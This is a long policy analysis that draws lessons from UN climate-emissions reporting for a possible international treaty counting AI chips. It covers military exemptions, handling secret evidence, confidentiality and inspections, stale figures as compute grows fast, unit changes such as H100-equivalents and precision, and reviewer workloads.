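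The effect of this exemption, as campaigners call it, depends on where the fuel is burned. Fuel that an army burns at home should still be counted somewhere in the national total, so the rules only let the state hide how much of that total is military. Fuel burned abroad or over the high seas may be missing from every national total.

*Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting* (Parkinson, 2025) cites a count in which only 37 of 70 leading countries reported any military data for 2023. According to Kinney and colleagues, only six countries (Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Cyprus) separated their military data well enough to earn a "fair" rating from the Military Emissions Gap project.

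Russia reports its military emissions together with those of other government agencies, which makes the combined figure hard to interpret. According to Alexander's *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, that figure fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, then rose to 42 million in 2023. The army is unlikely to have used less fuel in 2022. The civilian part may have shrunk, or Russia may have moved some emissions to another category, but outsiders can't tell which.

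China entered NO ("not occurring") for the whole category in its figures for 2021, although its military budget is the second largest in the world. If China counted its military fuel under another heading, the correct code would be IE ("included elsewhere").

The best evidence of the gap's size comes from defence ministries that publish their own figures. Parkinson compared these figures for five countries with what their governments had reported to the UN. The table gives direct emissions for 2021, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

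| State | Reported to the UN | Published by the defence ministry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.87 | 39.04 | 118% |
| United Kingdom | 1.58 | 2.50 | 58% |
| Germany | 0.99 | 1.31 | 32% |
| Australia | 0.82 | 0.92 | 12% |
| Canada | 0.28 | 0.99 | 254% |

Over two years, the ministries' figures were 95 percent higher on average than those reported to the UN. Some of the difference is probably counted elsewhere in the national totals. The British figure reported to the UN, for example, leaves out bases and army vehicles, which are probably under civilian headings. The American figure leaves out overseas operations, which may not be in any total. Even so, the American difference of 21 million tonnes is only about a third of 1 percent of the country's emissions.

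Kinney and colleagues give a much larger and better-known figure, putting the military share of global emissions at about 5.5 percent, and Parkinson gives a range of 3.3 to 7.0 percent. These estimates include supply-chain emissions, such as those from the steelworks and factories behind a tank. Inventories already count those emissions under industry and energy, so 5.5 percent is an estimate of the military's carbon footprint, not of the emissions missing from inventories. Parkinson suggests multiplying the emissions reported to the UN by 10 to 14 for a first approximation of a military's footprint, but the multiplier is extrapolated from Norway alone.

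The estimate is also old. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Military Climate Strategies* (2026) still uses about 5.5 percent, a figure based on 2019 data, though military spending has risen sharply since. Scientific American explains that militaries tend to be secretive, which leaves researchers with little data and no standard way to count emissions. Neimark, Otu‐Larbi and colleagues point out in *Israel-Gaza conflict carbon emissions exceeded 30 million tons* (2026) that war adds emissions that governments often don't report at all.

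Parkinson argues that governments have no convincing security reason to keep military emissions secret, since some countries already report them, even ones at war such as Ukraine. Kinney and colleagues add that more sensitive information, such as military purchases and the live positions of some ships and aircraft, is already public. Both are campaigning for disclosure, but the argument seems sound for fuel, because a rival can learn little about how well an army fights from a yearly total. It is less convincing for compute, because the number of accelerators a defence ministry holds is a good indication of what it can do with AI.

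The special treatment of military emissions has lasted almost three decades, which is the more worrying lesson for a compute treaty. A military exemption for AI chips might be just as hard to remove, and it would do more damage. A government gains little by classifying a civilian cement plant as military, but under a ceiling on compute, State A could get below the 300,000 threshold by transferring 8,000 B200s to its defence ministry on paper without moving them.

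### Evidence that State A can't see

A state's secrets are only half the problem, because the evidence against it may be secret too.

Paragraph 77 of the UNFCCC's 2014 guidelines lets reviewers compare a state's activity data with other authoritative sources. If they find a significant difference, they should share the data they used with the state, where possible. If they can't share the data, they should not base a recommendation in their report on that comparison.

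This rarely matters in climate review. The reviewers who found Ireland's lead refinery used public figures from the US Geological Survey. Sharing the data also helps the reviewers, because the state may be able to explain the difference or show that the outside source is wrong.

Suppose State A has hidden its 34,000 B200s in eight unmarked buildings, and an informant working for State B has photographed the inside of one. State B shows the photographs to the review team on condition that State A never sees them, because the camera angle would reveal who took them.

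The team can ask State A what is in the building. State A replies that it is a cold store and sends a plausible floor plan. Reviewers must presume the worst about a state that withholds data, but that rule probably doesn't help here, because State A has answered. The team can still report that 34,000 chips are unaccounted for, because it can show State A the supplier records. Under paragraph 77, it can't recommend that State A declare the building.

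If State A had made the chips itself or bought them from smugglers, there would be no supplier records to show. The photographs would be the only evidence, and the report could not include any recommendations. Paragraph 77 would therefore protect a state most when the other checks are weakest.

There are still good reasons for the rule. State B might have forged the photographs to embarrass a rival, or its informant might have mistaken ordinary servers for B200s. State A can't defend itself against evidence it hasn't seen, and other governments can't judge whether the reviewers were right to believe the evidence.

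Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 states are hiding chips. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 8 of them but also wrongly suspect 9 of the 90 honest states. If reviewers published findings on this evidence alone, they would accuse 17 states, 9 of them innocent. If they ignored the evidence, they would miss all 8. If they could instead inspect the 17 suspects, and found the chips in three-quarters of the real cases, they would catch 6 states without accusing any honest one. But they would also inspect 9 honest states unnecessarily and miss 2 of the 8 correctly suspected states.

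This suggests keeping paragraph 77 for findings but letting secret evidence prompt an inspection, as a whistleblower's tip could.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has struggled with the same problem. In 2008 it asked Iran about alleged weapons research, using documents that came partly from other governments. It was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of this material. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the agency's board did not close the matter until December 2015.

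UNFCCC's 2002 comparison of treaty practice describes two arrangements that could help. The World Trade Organization requires anyone who submits confidential information in a review of a dispute over preshipment inspection of goods to include a non-confidential summary. State B could likewise tell State A that "several thousand AI servers" are at a given address, without producing the photographs. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, allows reports to identify informants by a code name or number. Neither method protects a source completely. If only a dozen people know what is in the building, the address alone may identify the informant, and State B might prefer to say nothing.

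### Ways to check a secret

The easiest way for a state to protect a secret is to publish less detailed figures. State A could publish its national total without a list of sites, or just a range, such as 300,000 to 350,000 H100e. Other governments would know from the range that State A is above the threshold and has to accept the extra duties. But State A could add 30,000 H100e without leaving the range, and outsiders could not check the sum without the list of sites. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat goes further and combines production data from many states. Doing the same with compute would protect State A even better, but other governments could not use the combined figure to hold State A to a ceiling.

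Wide totals also hide less from some governments than from others. Governments of countries where chip companies are based can find out what those companies sold to State A, whatever State A publishes. State A can't find out what those countries hold in the same way, so it might reasonably ask every state to report at the same level of detail.

With supervised viewing, reviewers can see the full list of sites and compare it with supplier records. Other governments learn only that the reviewers were satisfied, so they have to trust about seven people. Under the 2014 timetable, a state's comments on the draft report could arrive 14 weeks after the review week. If State A disputed a figure then, reviewers who hadn't been allowed to keep copies could not look at the list again.

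A digital fingerprint could solve part of this problem. State A would add some random text to its list, run the result through a public formula that produces a short code, and give the code to the secretariat. The random text would prevent anyone from reconstructing the list from the code, and changing even one serial number would produce a different code. Reviewers who returned a year later could therefore tell whether State A was showing them the same list, but not whether the list was true.

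State A may also doubt that the reviewers will keep its secrets. The climate regime relies mainly on signed promises and the threat of a ban, which is a mild punishment for someone who could sell the location of a military cluster. State A could insist that reviewers pass its own security checks. Its security service would then control who joined the team and would be unlikely to approve anyone from a rival state. A report by reviewers State A had chosen would not reassure State B.

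Permanent inspectors employed by the treaty body would be a better compromise, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. According to UNFCCC's comparison, each job description in that treaty's secretariat specifies how much confidential information the employee may see. Staff who leak information face strict discipline, and the director-general reports every year on how the rules are working. The director-general can also classify information as confidential, whereas climate reviewers leave that decision to the state. A compute treaty should probably also let its director reject a state's claim that information is confidential, because states could otherwise cite "national security" to withhold information about any data centre.

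Another option is to keep the raw data away from governments. Since 1976, makers of fluorocarbons, a group of chemicals that includes many refrigerants, have voluntarily reported their production and sales to independent accountants, who combine the figures before publication. Chip companies could also report their sales to accountants, who would publish total deliveries by country. Competitors would not see each other's sales, and the treaty body would get an outside check on each declaration. However, the accountants could count only what the companies reported, and a state-owned chip maker might not take part.

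Weapons inspectors can examine a site without seeing everything in it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. The IAEA's model additional protocol, which widens its inspectors' access, also lets states protect commercial secrets during a visit.

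These methods would suit a chip count quite well. State A could switch off the screens and cover the network equipment, then let inspectors open randomly chosen servers. The inspectors would learn how many B200s were in the hall but not what the chips were being used for. They would also learn the address, which State A could not make secret again if somebody leaked it. And they might miss some hardware unless they could look under every cover.

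The weapons treaties also show the limits of strict rules. During the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Nuclear inspection applies most fully to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to open their military sites. If the largest holders of AI chips insisted on the same exemption, a compute treaty would hardly check them, even though it checked small holders thoroughly.

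### How much to publish

One reason to publish less is that more states might join. A government that expects its data centres to appear on a public map may refuse to sign, or may sign and lie, but it might tell inspectors the truth if a confidentiality code protected its data. In 2003 the UNFCCC secretariat made a similar prediction, that states might provide more confidential data once there were procedures to protect it. Publication could also make competition worse, because State B might order more chips if it learned that State A had twice as many as expected.

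The case against secrecy is that declarations are supposed to reassure other governments, which can't be reassured by numbers they never see. According to UNFCCC's comparison, confidentiality claims over data used to judge compliance make the entire process less transparent, and states need to know that "free riders" aren't undercutting their efforts. Secret figures also get less scrutiny. Because the UK's official estimate of its refrigerant emissions was public, outside scientists were able to find that it was too high. Only the inspectors could find a similar mistake in a secret compute declaration.

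Governments could share figures with each other without publishing them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state can see another's confidential data if it promises in writing to keep them secret, though no state had asked to by 2002. States would be much more interested in their rivals' AI chips, and with so many governments reading the figures, somebody would probably leak them.

On balance, states should publish their national totals by chip model and show the list of sites only to inspectors. Other governments need these totals to judge whether a state is keeping to a ceiling, and the totals don't reveal potential military targets. Some defence ministries would object even to publishing totals, but a treaty that let them leave out their chips could not enforce a ceiling on any state.

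The review report should also state how much of the declared total the inspectors have verified. If State A declared all 318,000 H100e but refused to let anyone see its defence ministry's B200s, the report could state that inspectors had verified 241,000, or 76 percent. State B would still not know whether the declaration was accurate for the other 77,000, but it could ask for a limit on the unverified share in the next round of negotiations.

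## When hardware changes faster than the reports

Suppose State A hides nothing and inspectors verify all 318,000 of its H100e. Their report could still mislead other governments if it came out two years after the count, because State A might have several times as many chips by then. Emissions inventories are also published about two years late, but this does little harm because emissions change slowly.

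### How old a reviewed figure is

Industrialised states' inventories are due each April and end with the year two years earlier. Ireland's total for 2021 aged like this:

| Date | Step | Months since the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ireland submits its inventory | 15 |
| September 2023 | The expert team reviews it | 21 |
| February 2024 | The secretariat publishes the review report | 25 |

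Most of the delay comes before the review. Statisticians need over a year to gather fuel returns, farm surveys and factory data. Writing the review report is scheduled to take 20 weeks, less than a fifth of the 25 months, so faster reviewers alone would not make the figures much more current.

The Paris rules can make a reviewed figure even older, because expert teams now examine inventories only every second year. Ireland's first transparency report was due at the end of 2024, and the rules allowed its inventory to end with 2022 data. The review report is dated June 2026, so a 2022 figure would have been 41 months old by then. Developing countries that need flexibility may end their inventories a year earlier.

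Compute declarations could avoid much of the early delay, because a data-centre operator already knows how many accelerators it has. Inventory compilers have to wait for fuel sellers to report their sales before they can work out how much petrol a country burned.

### What two years does to a compute figure

National emissions usually change by a few percent a year. Even in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air and road travel, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by only about 5 percent.

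AI compute grows much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's customers rushed to buy the H100.

Those figures describe new sales, but a treaty would count the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, doubling every seven and a half months. The stock grew faster than sales because few chips were left over from before the boom. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should slow to about that rate.

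The share of today's stock that an old figure shows depends on its age and the doubling time:

share shown = 2^(−age ÷ doubling time)

If the stock of hardware doubles every 12 months, a 24-month-old figure equals a quarter of the current stock. The table gives the result for other cases, with emissions for comparison.

| Age of the figure | Emissions growing 3% a year | Compute doubling every 12 months | Every 9 months | Every 7 months |
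|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 84% | 79% | 74% |
| 12 months | 97% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 24 months | 94% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| 41 months | 90% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

This would undermine any threshold. A state that had 75,000 H100e and doubled its stock every nine months would reach 300,000 in a year and a half. On Ireland's timetable, reviewers would publish the 75,000 figure seven months later.

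A single state's compute can also grow much faster than the world average, since one new site may hold more than all its existing ones combined. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100e, nearly five times State A's whole fleet.

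Growth may slow, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI points out that further rapid increases are not guaranteed. But even if the stock took two years to double, a figure 25 months old would still leave out half of it.

### Methods that outlast the hardware

The rules for estimating emissions also go out of date. At Kyoto in 1997, the Parties endorsed the IPCC's revised 1996 guidelines, and industrialised states used them for the annual inventories due from 2000. The 2006 Guidelines became compulsory for those states only in 2015, nine years after the IPCC issued them. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developing countries kept the 1996 version as their standard for longer. The Paris rules required them to use the 2006 version starting with their first transparency reports, due in 2024. States can choose whether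 to use the 2019 refinement.

Much of this delay is deliberate. Experts draft each set of guidelines, other experts review it, and governments join a second round of review before the IPCC approves it. The Parties then negotiate over whether to adopt it. Software can add to the delay. When the Parties adopted the 2006 Guidelines for inventories due in 2015, they had to allow for late submissions in case the secretariat's reporting program wasn't ready.

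Nvidia would have released several generations of chips in the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* dates the first shipments of the A100 to June 2020, the H100 to late 2022, the B200 to late 2024 and the B300 to mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, by October 2026. If a treaty body had issued a rulebook when the A100 came out, and governments had taken as long to make it binding as they did with the 2006 Guidelines, the rules would take effect in 2029.

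New chips also replace older ones quickly. Within about half a year of its launch, the B300 provided most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of Google's TPUs than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average TPU shipped therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. A compiler who used the previous quarter's average would have underestimated the computing power of the new shipments by about a sixth.

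The comparison with the IPCC is a little unfair, because a new chip usually needs only a new line in the table of conversion factors. The method of multiplying the number of chips by a factor stays the same.

Sometimes the definitions need to change too. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, at 6 million. Each of these chips contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and Huang was counting dies, so the usual count would have been 3 million. A state that followed Nvidia's new usage could declare twice as many B200s as a neighbour with the same hardware. Epoch AI also notes that Blackwell chips are rated about 10 percent faster in the GB200 systems that Nvidia mostly sells than as standalone B200s. If all of State A's 60,000 B200s were in such systems, its total would rise by about 14,000 H100e.

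### Recalculating the past

When a state changes its method, it also recalculates earlier years, as in the coal example. Under UNFCCC decision 24/CP.19, a state that lacks the old data should fill the gap with one of the IPCC's techniques and document what it did.

The same principle applies when the Parties change the warming values used to compare different gases. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the Kyoto Protocol's first period and as 25 in inventories from 2015, and it counts as 28 under the Paris Agreement. The IPCC publishes new values as the science develops, but the Parties decide which to use.

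Take the country from the earlier example, with 91.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal and about 714,000 tonnes of methane from cattle:

| Value for methane | Coal | Cattle | Total (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 91.8 | 15.0 | 106.8 |
| 25 | 91.8 | 17.9 | 109.7 |
| 28 | 91.8 | 20.0 | 111.8 |

The total rises by nearly 5 percent even though the cattle emit no more methane. The country applies the new value to all years, so its trend hardly changes unless the mix of gases changes over time.

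If states declared how many chips of each model they had, the treaty body could revise a model's conversion factor and quickly recalculate every state's past totals. A state that had declared only a total in H100-equivalents, or had estimated its compute from electricity use, would first have to find out which chips it had at the time. This is a good reason to require counts by model from the start.

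Unless earlier figures are recalculated, readers will compare figures produced by different methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured performance in 16-bit operations and gave China about 15 percent of the total in its dataset of large clusters. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit operations for its chip data, and its customs-based estimate puts about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 in China. Most of the difference could come from the change of method, so the two figures don't show that China lost a third of its share.

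### When the unit changes

The Scher draft defines an H100e at 16-bit precision. As developers move to lower precision, a treaty body would eventually want to update the definition to match, and the change would help some states more than others.

Suppose State B's 500,000 H100e are all H100s. The table rates both states' fleets in four ways.

| Reference precision | State A (H100e) | State B (H100e) | State A's share |
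|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 318,000 | 500,000 | 39% |
| 8-bit, whole numbers or floating-point | 318,000 | 500,000 | 39% |
| 8-bit, floating-point only | 302,000 | 500,000 | 38% |
| 4-bit | 454,000 | 500,000 | 48% |

Moving from 16 to 8 bits makes no difference if the rules accept whole-number arithmetic, as Epoch AI does, because all three of State A's chip models then run twice as fast. If the rules required 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 doesn't support, compilers would have to rate that chip at its 16-bit speed. This would halve its conversion factor and leave State A barely above the 300,000 threshold.

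Some chips count for less even under the looser rule. Google's TPU v4 runs at about 275 trillion operations per second at either precision, so it counts as 0.28 H100e at 16 bits but 0.14 at 8 bits, the factor implied by Epoch AI's sales table. A state with many of these older chips would lose half their declared capacity if the measure changed from 16 bits to 8.

The shift is largest at 4 bits, because the B200 has a 4-bit mode and the H100 doesn't. State A's share of the two fleets would rise from 39 to 48 percent even if no new chips were delivered. If members paid for the inspectorate in proportion to their compute, State A would pay more.

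Recalculating earlier years would not solve this. In the coal example, the new factor lowered every year by the same proportion, so the trend stayed the same. A change to 4-bit precision raises the figures for only the newest chips. Suppose State A's fleet a year ago was the same except that it had no B200s. Its stock then grew from 181,500 H100e to 318,000 (75 percent) if measured at 16 bits, or to 454,000 (150 percent) at 4 bits. If a treaty allowed states to double their compute in that year, State A would be in compliance at 16 bits and in breach at 4 bits.

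The Kyoto Protocol handled this problem sensibly by allowing a new warming value to apply only to targets that the Parties adopted after the revision. No state could therefore miss a target because scientists had revised the value for methane. A compute treaty could keep each limit in the unit that applied when members agreed to it, and also publish totals in the new unit. The treaty would need short commitment periods, perhaps two years, or the old unit would stop being a useful measure before the limit expired.

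The body would not need to change the precision often. According to Epoch AI, past number formats took three to four years to come into widespread use. That leaves time to announce a change in advance and collect a round of declarations in both units.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Gains in efficiency are a problem for a compute treaty because its members care about what the chips can do. They aren't a problem for a climate treaty, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whether a country emits it while producing $1,000 of goods or $2,000.

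*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, 750 times less. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, which covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill and finds that the cost fell by an average of 47 percent each quarter.

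Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as it did the year before. The remaining factor of almost nine (13 divided by 1.5) must come from better algorithms, smaller models, more efficient use of the chips and perhaps thinner profit margins.

If all of that factor came from doing the same work with less computation, about 34,000 H100e could do next year what 300,000 can do now. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since prices are an imperfect guide to computation and developers may tune their models to well-known tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly, between five- and tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and only 3.2-fold on another. But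 even with a fivefold fall, part of it due to cheaper chips, about 90,000 H100e could do next year what 300,000 can do now.

These estimates concern the cost of running a model at a level of ability already reached. Pushing the frontier still takes more hardware every year, and the compute that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold annually since 2020. A threshold therefore still has some use in limiting who can build the most advanced models, but much less in keeping an existing ability out of reach. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open models a year or less behind the frontier can run on a consumer graphics card, which no compute declaration would include.

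No recalculation can correct for this, because the chip counts and conversion factors were right all along. The treaty's members would have to change the threshold itself, and the direction depends on what it is for:

- If the extra duties are meant for the largest holders, the threshold should rise with the world's stock. A limit of 300,000 H100e was about 1.5 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and members could fix the percentage instead of the number.
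- If the threshold is meant to catch any state able to run a dangerous model, it should fall as algorithms improve.

If the threshold is a fixed number, the treaty gradually fails in two ways. More states cross the threshold as they buy chips, which uses up reviewers' time, and states below it become able to do things that only the largest holders could do when the treaty began.

Lowering a threshold brings new states under the extra duties, so those states will resist it. Members could agree on a schedule, say a cut of a third each year unless they vote otherwise, before anyone knows exactly which states it will bring in. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Inspectors would find such research far harder to detect than a hall full of servers.

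### Faster reports and the people to check them

The simplest remedy for old figures is to report more often. There are too few climate experts to review full inventories four times a year, and a compute treaty would probably face a similar shortage. State A could instead send a short quarterly notice listing the chips it had added, removed or moved since the last one, and staff would compare the list with the suppliers' records.

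Under the simplified climate review, Ireland received its final report ten weeks after submitting its 2025 inventory. If states sent a notice within 30 days of the end of each quarter and the checks took as long as Ireland's, the figure would be a little over three months old when published. If the stock doubled every nine months, that figure would cover about 77 percent of the current stock, compared with 15 percent on the timetable of Ireland's 2023 review.

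A state might also have to report any addition of more than 10,000 H100e within a week or two, so that a big new site would be reported before the end of the quarter. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia used both scheduled and event-based reporting, with a full exchange of data every six months and notices of many changes within days. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI, so an earlier notice could be given when construction begins. Most of these notices would come from the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and their combined share has been growing, according to Epoch AI.

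Notices are only useful for comparing states if every state counts its chips on the same day. At current growth in sales, a state that counted three months before its rival would appear to have about 20 percent fewer chips even if their fleets were identical. Chips that moved between two states in the meantime could appear in both declarations or in neither. Fixed reference dates add almost no work for reviewers, although all the declarations then arrive at once. A state that wanted to cheat would also know exactly when to have its chips elsewhere. The treaty body could discourage this by occasionally asking for the stock on a randomly chosen past date.

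Early figures will contain mistakes, so states need a way to correct them. Climate statisticians already publish early estimates and revise them later, outside the UN process. EU countries send the European Commission an approximate inventory for the previous year by the end of July, and Germany publishes its first estimate in March. The final figures follow months later.

A rough early count can be far more informative than a precise late one. Epoch AI checked its estimates of Nvidia's shipments up to October 2025 against totals disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch estimated 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. Its Blackwell estimate, which it worked out from revenue and prices, was about 15 percent too low, but a perfect count from two years earlier would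 have included no Blackwell chips at all.

Provisional figures can be abused. A state near a threshold could report a low number each quarter and correct it once nobody was paying attention. A treaty could discourage this by backdating any duties the corrected figure triggers to the original reference date, and by having reviewers examine every upward correction above, say, 5 percent.

States that send nothing need a different rule. The secretariat could assume that their stock had grown at the world average rate since their last verified figure, much as Kyoto reviewers made a cautious estimate when a state failed to support its own figures. If State A missed two quarterly notices and the world average was 2.5-fold growth a year, the secretariat would raise its estimate of State A's stock from 318,000 H100e to about 503,000. State A could replace that estimate at any time by sending the real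 number.

Someone also has to keep the conversion factors up to date. The IPCC runs an Emission Factor Database to which anyone can propose new values, and an editorial board checks whether they are scientifically sound. This is much quicker than writing new guidelines, but the values are not binding. Compilers are responsible for their own use of them, and industrialised states must show that a value suits their circumstances and is more accurate than the default. Those conditions make sense for coal, which varies from mine to mine, but a B200 chip is the same in every country, so a technical body for compute could issue one binding factor per chip model.

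The body's workload would be modest. Epoch AI's hardware database covers just over 180 accelerators from the deep learning era, so a full table would fill a few pages. The body's decisions would still be contentious, because the factor it assigns to a chip can push a state over a threshold, and manufacturers might lobby for favourable ratings. It would be safer for the body to rate new chips by a fixed formula and for the treaty's members to decide any changes to that formula, such as adding a new numerical precision.

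The table compares the time each remedy might take for 50 states. The 90 days for a full review come from Pulles's average for climate inventories, and the other workloads are guesses meant to show the scale.

| Task | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every state each year | 90 days per state | 4,500 |
| Full review of every state each quarter | 90 days per state, four times | 18,000 |
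| Quarterly notices | 2 days per notice | 400 |
| Event-based notices | 100 notices, 3 days each | 300 |
| New conversion factors | 20 chip models, 5 days each | 100 |
| Corrections to provisional figures | 5 days per state | 250 |

The last four tasks add up to 1,050 days, less than a quarter of what annual full reviews would take. If full reviews happened only every second year, the whole system would need about 3,300 days, fewer than climate review used in the years when it covered the inventories of all 44 industrialised states. Review would be less thorough, because a two-day check can't establish whether the chips are in the racks, but governments would get figures about three months old.

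The smaller tasks would suit permanent staff better than experts on loan. A government may release an engineer for a review week scheduled months ahead, but a notice of 50,000 new chips could arrive at any time and would need checking within days.
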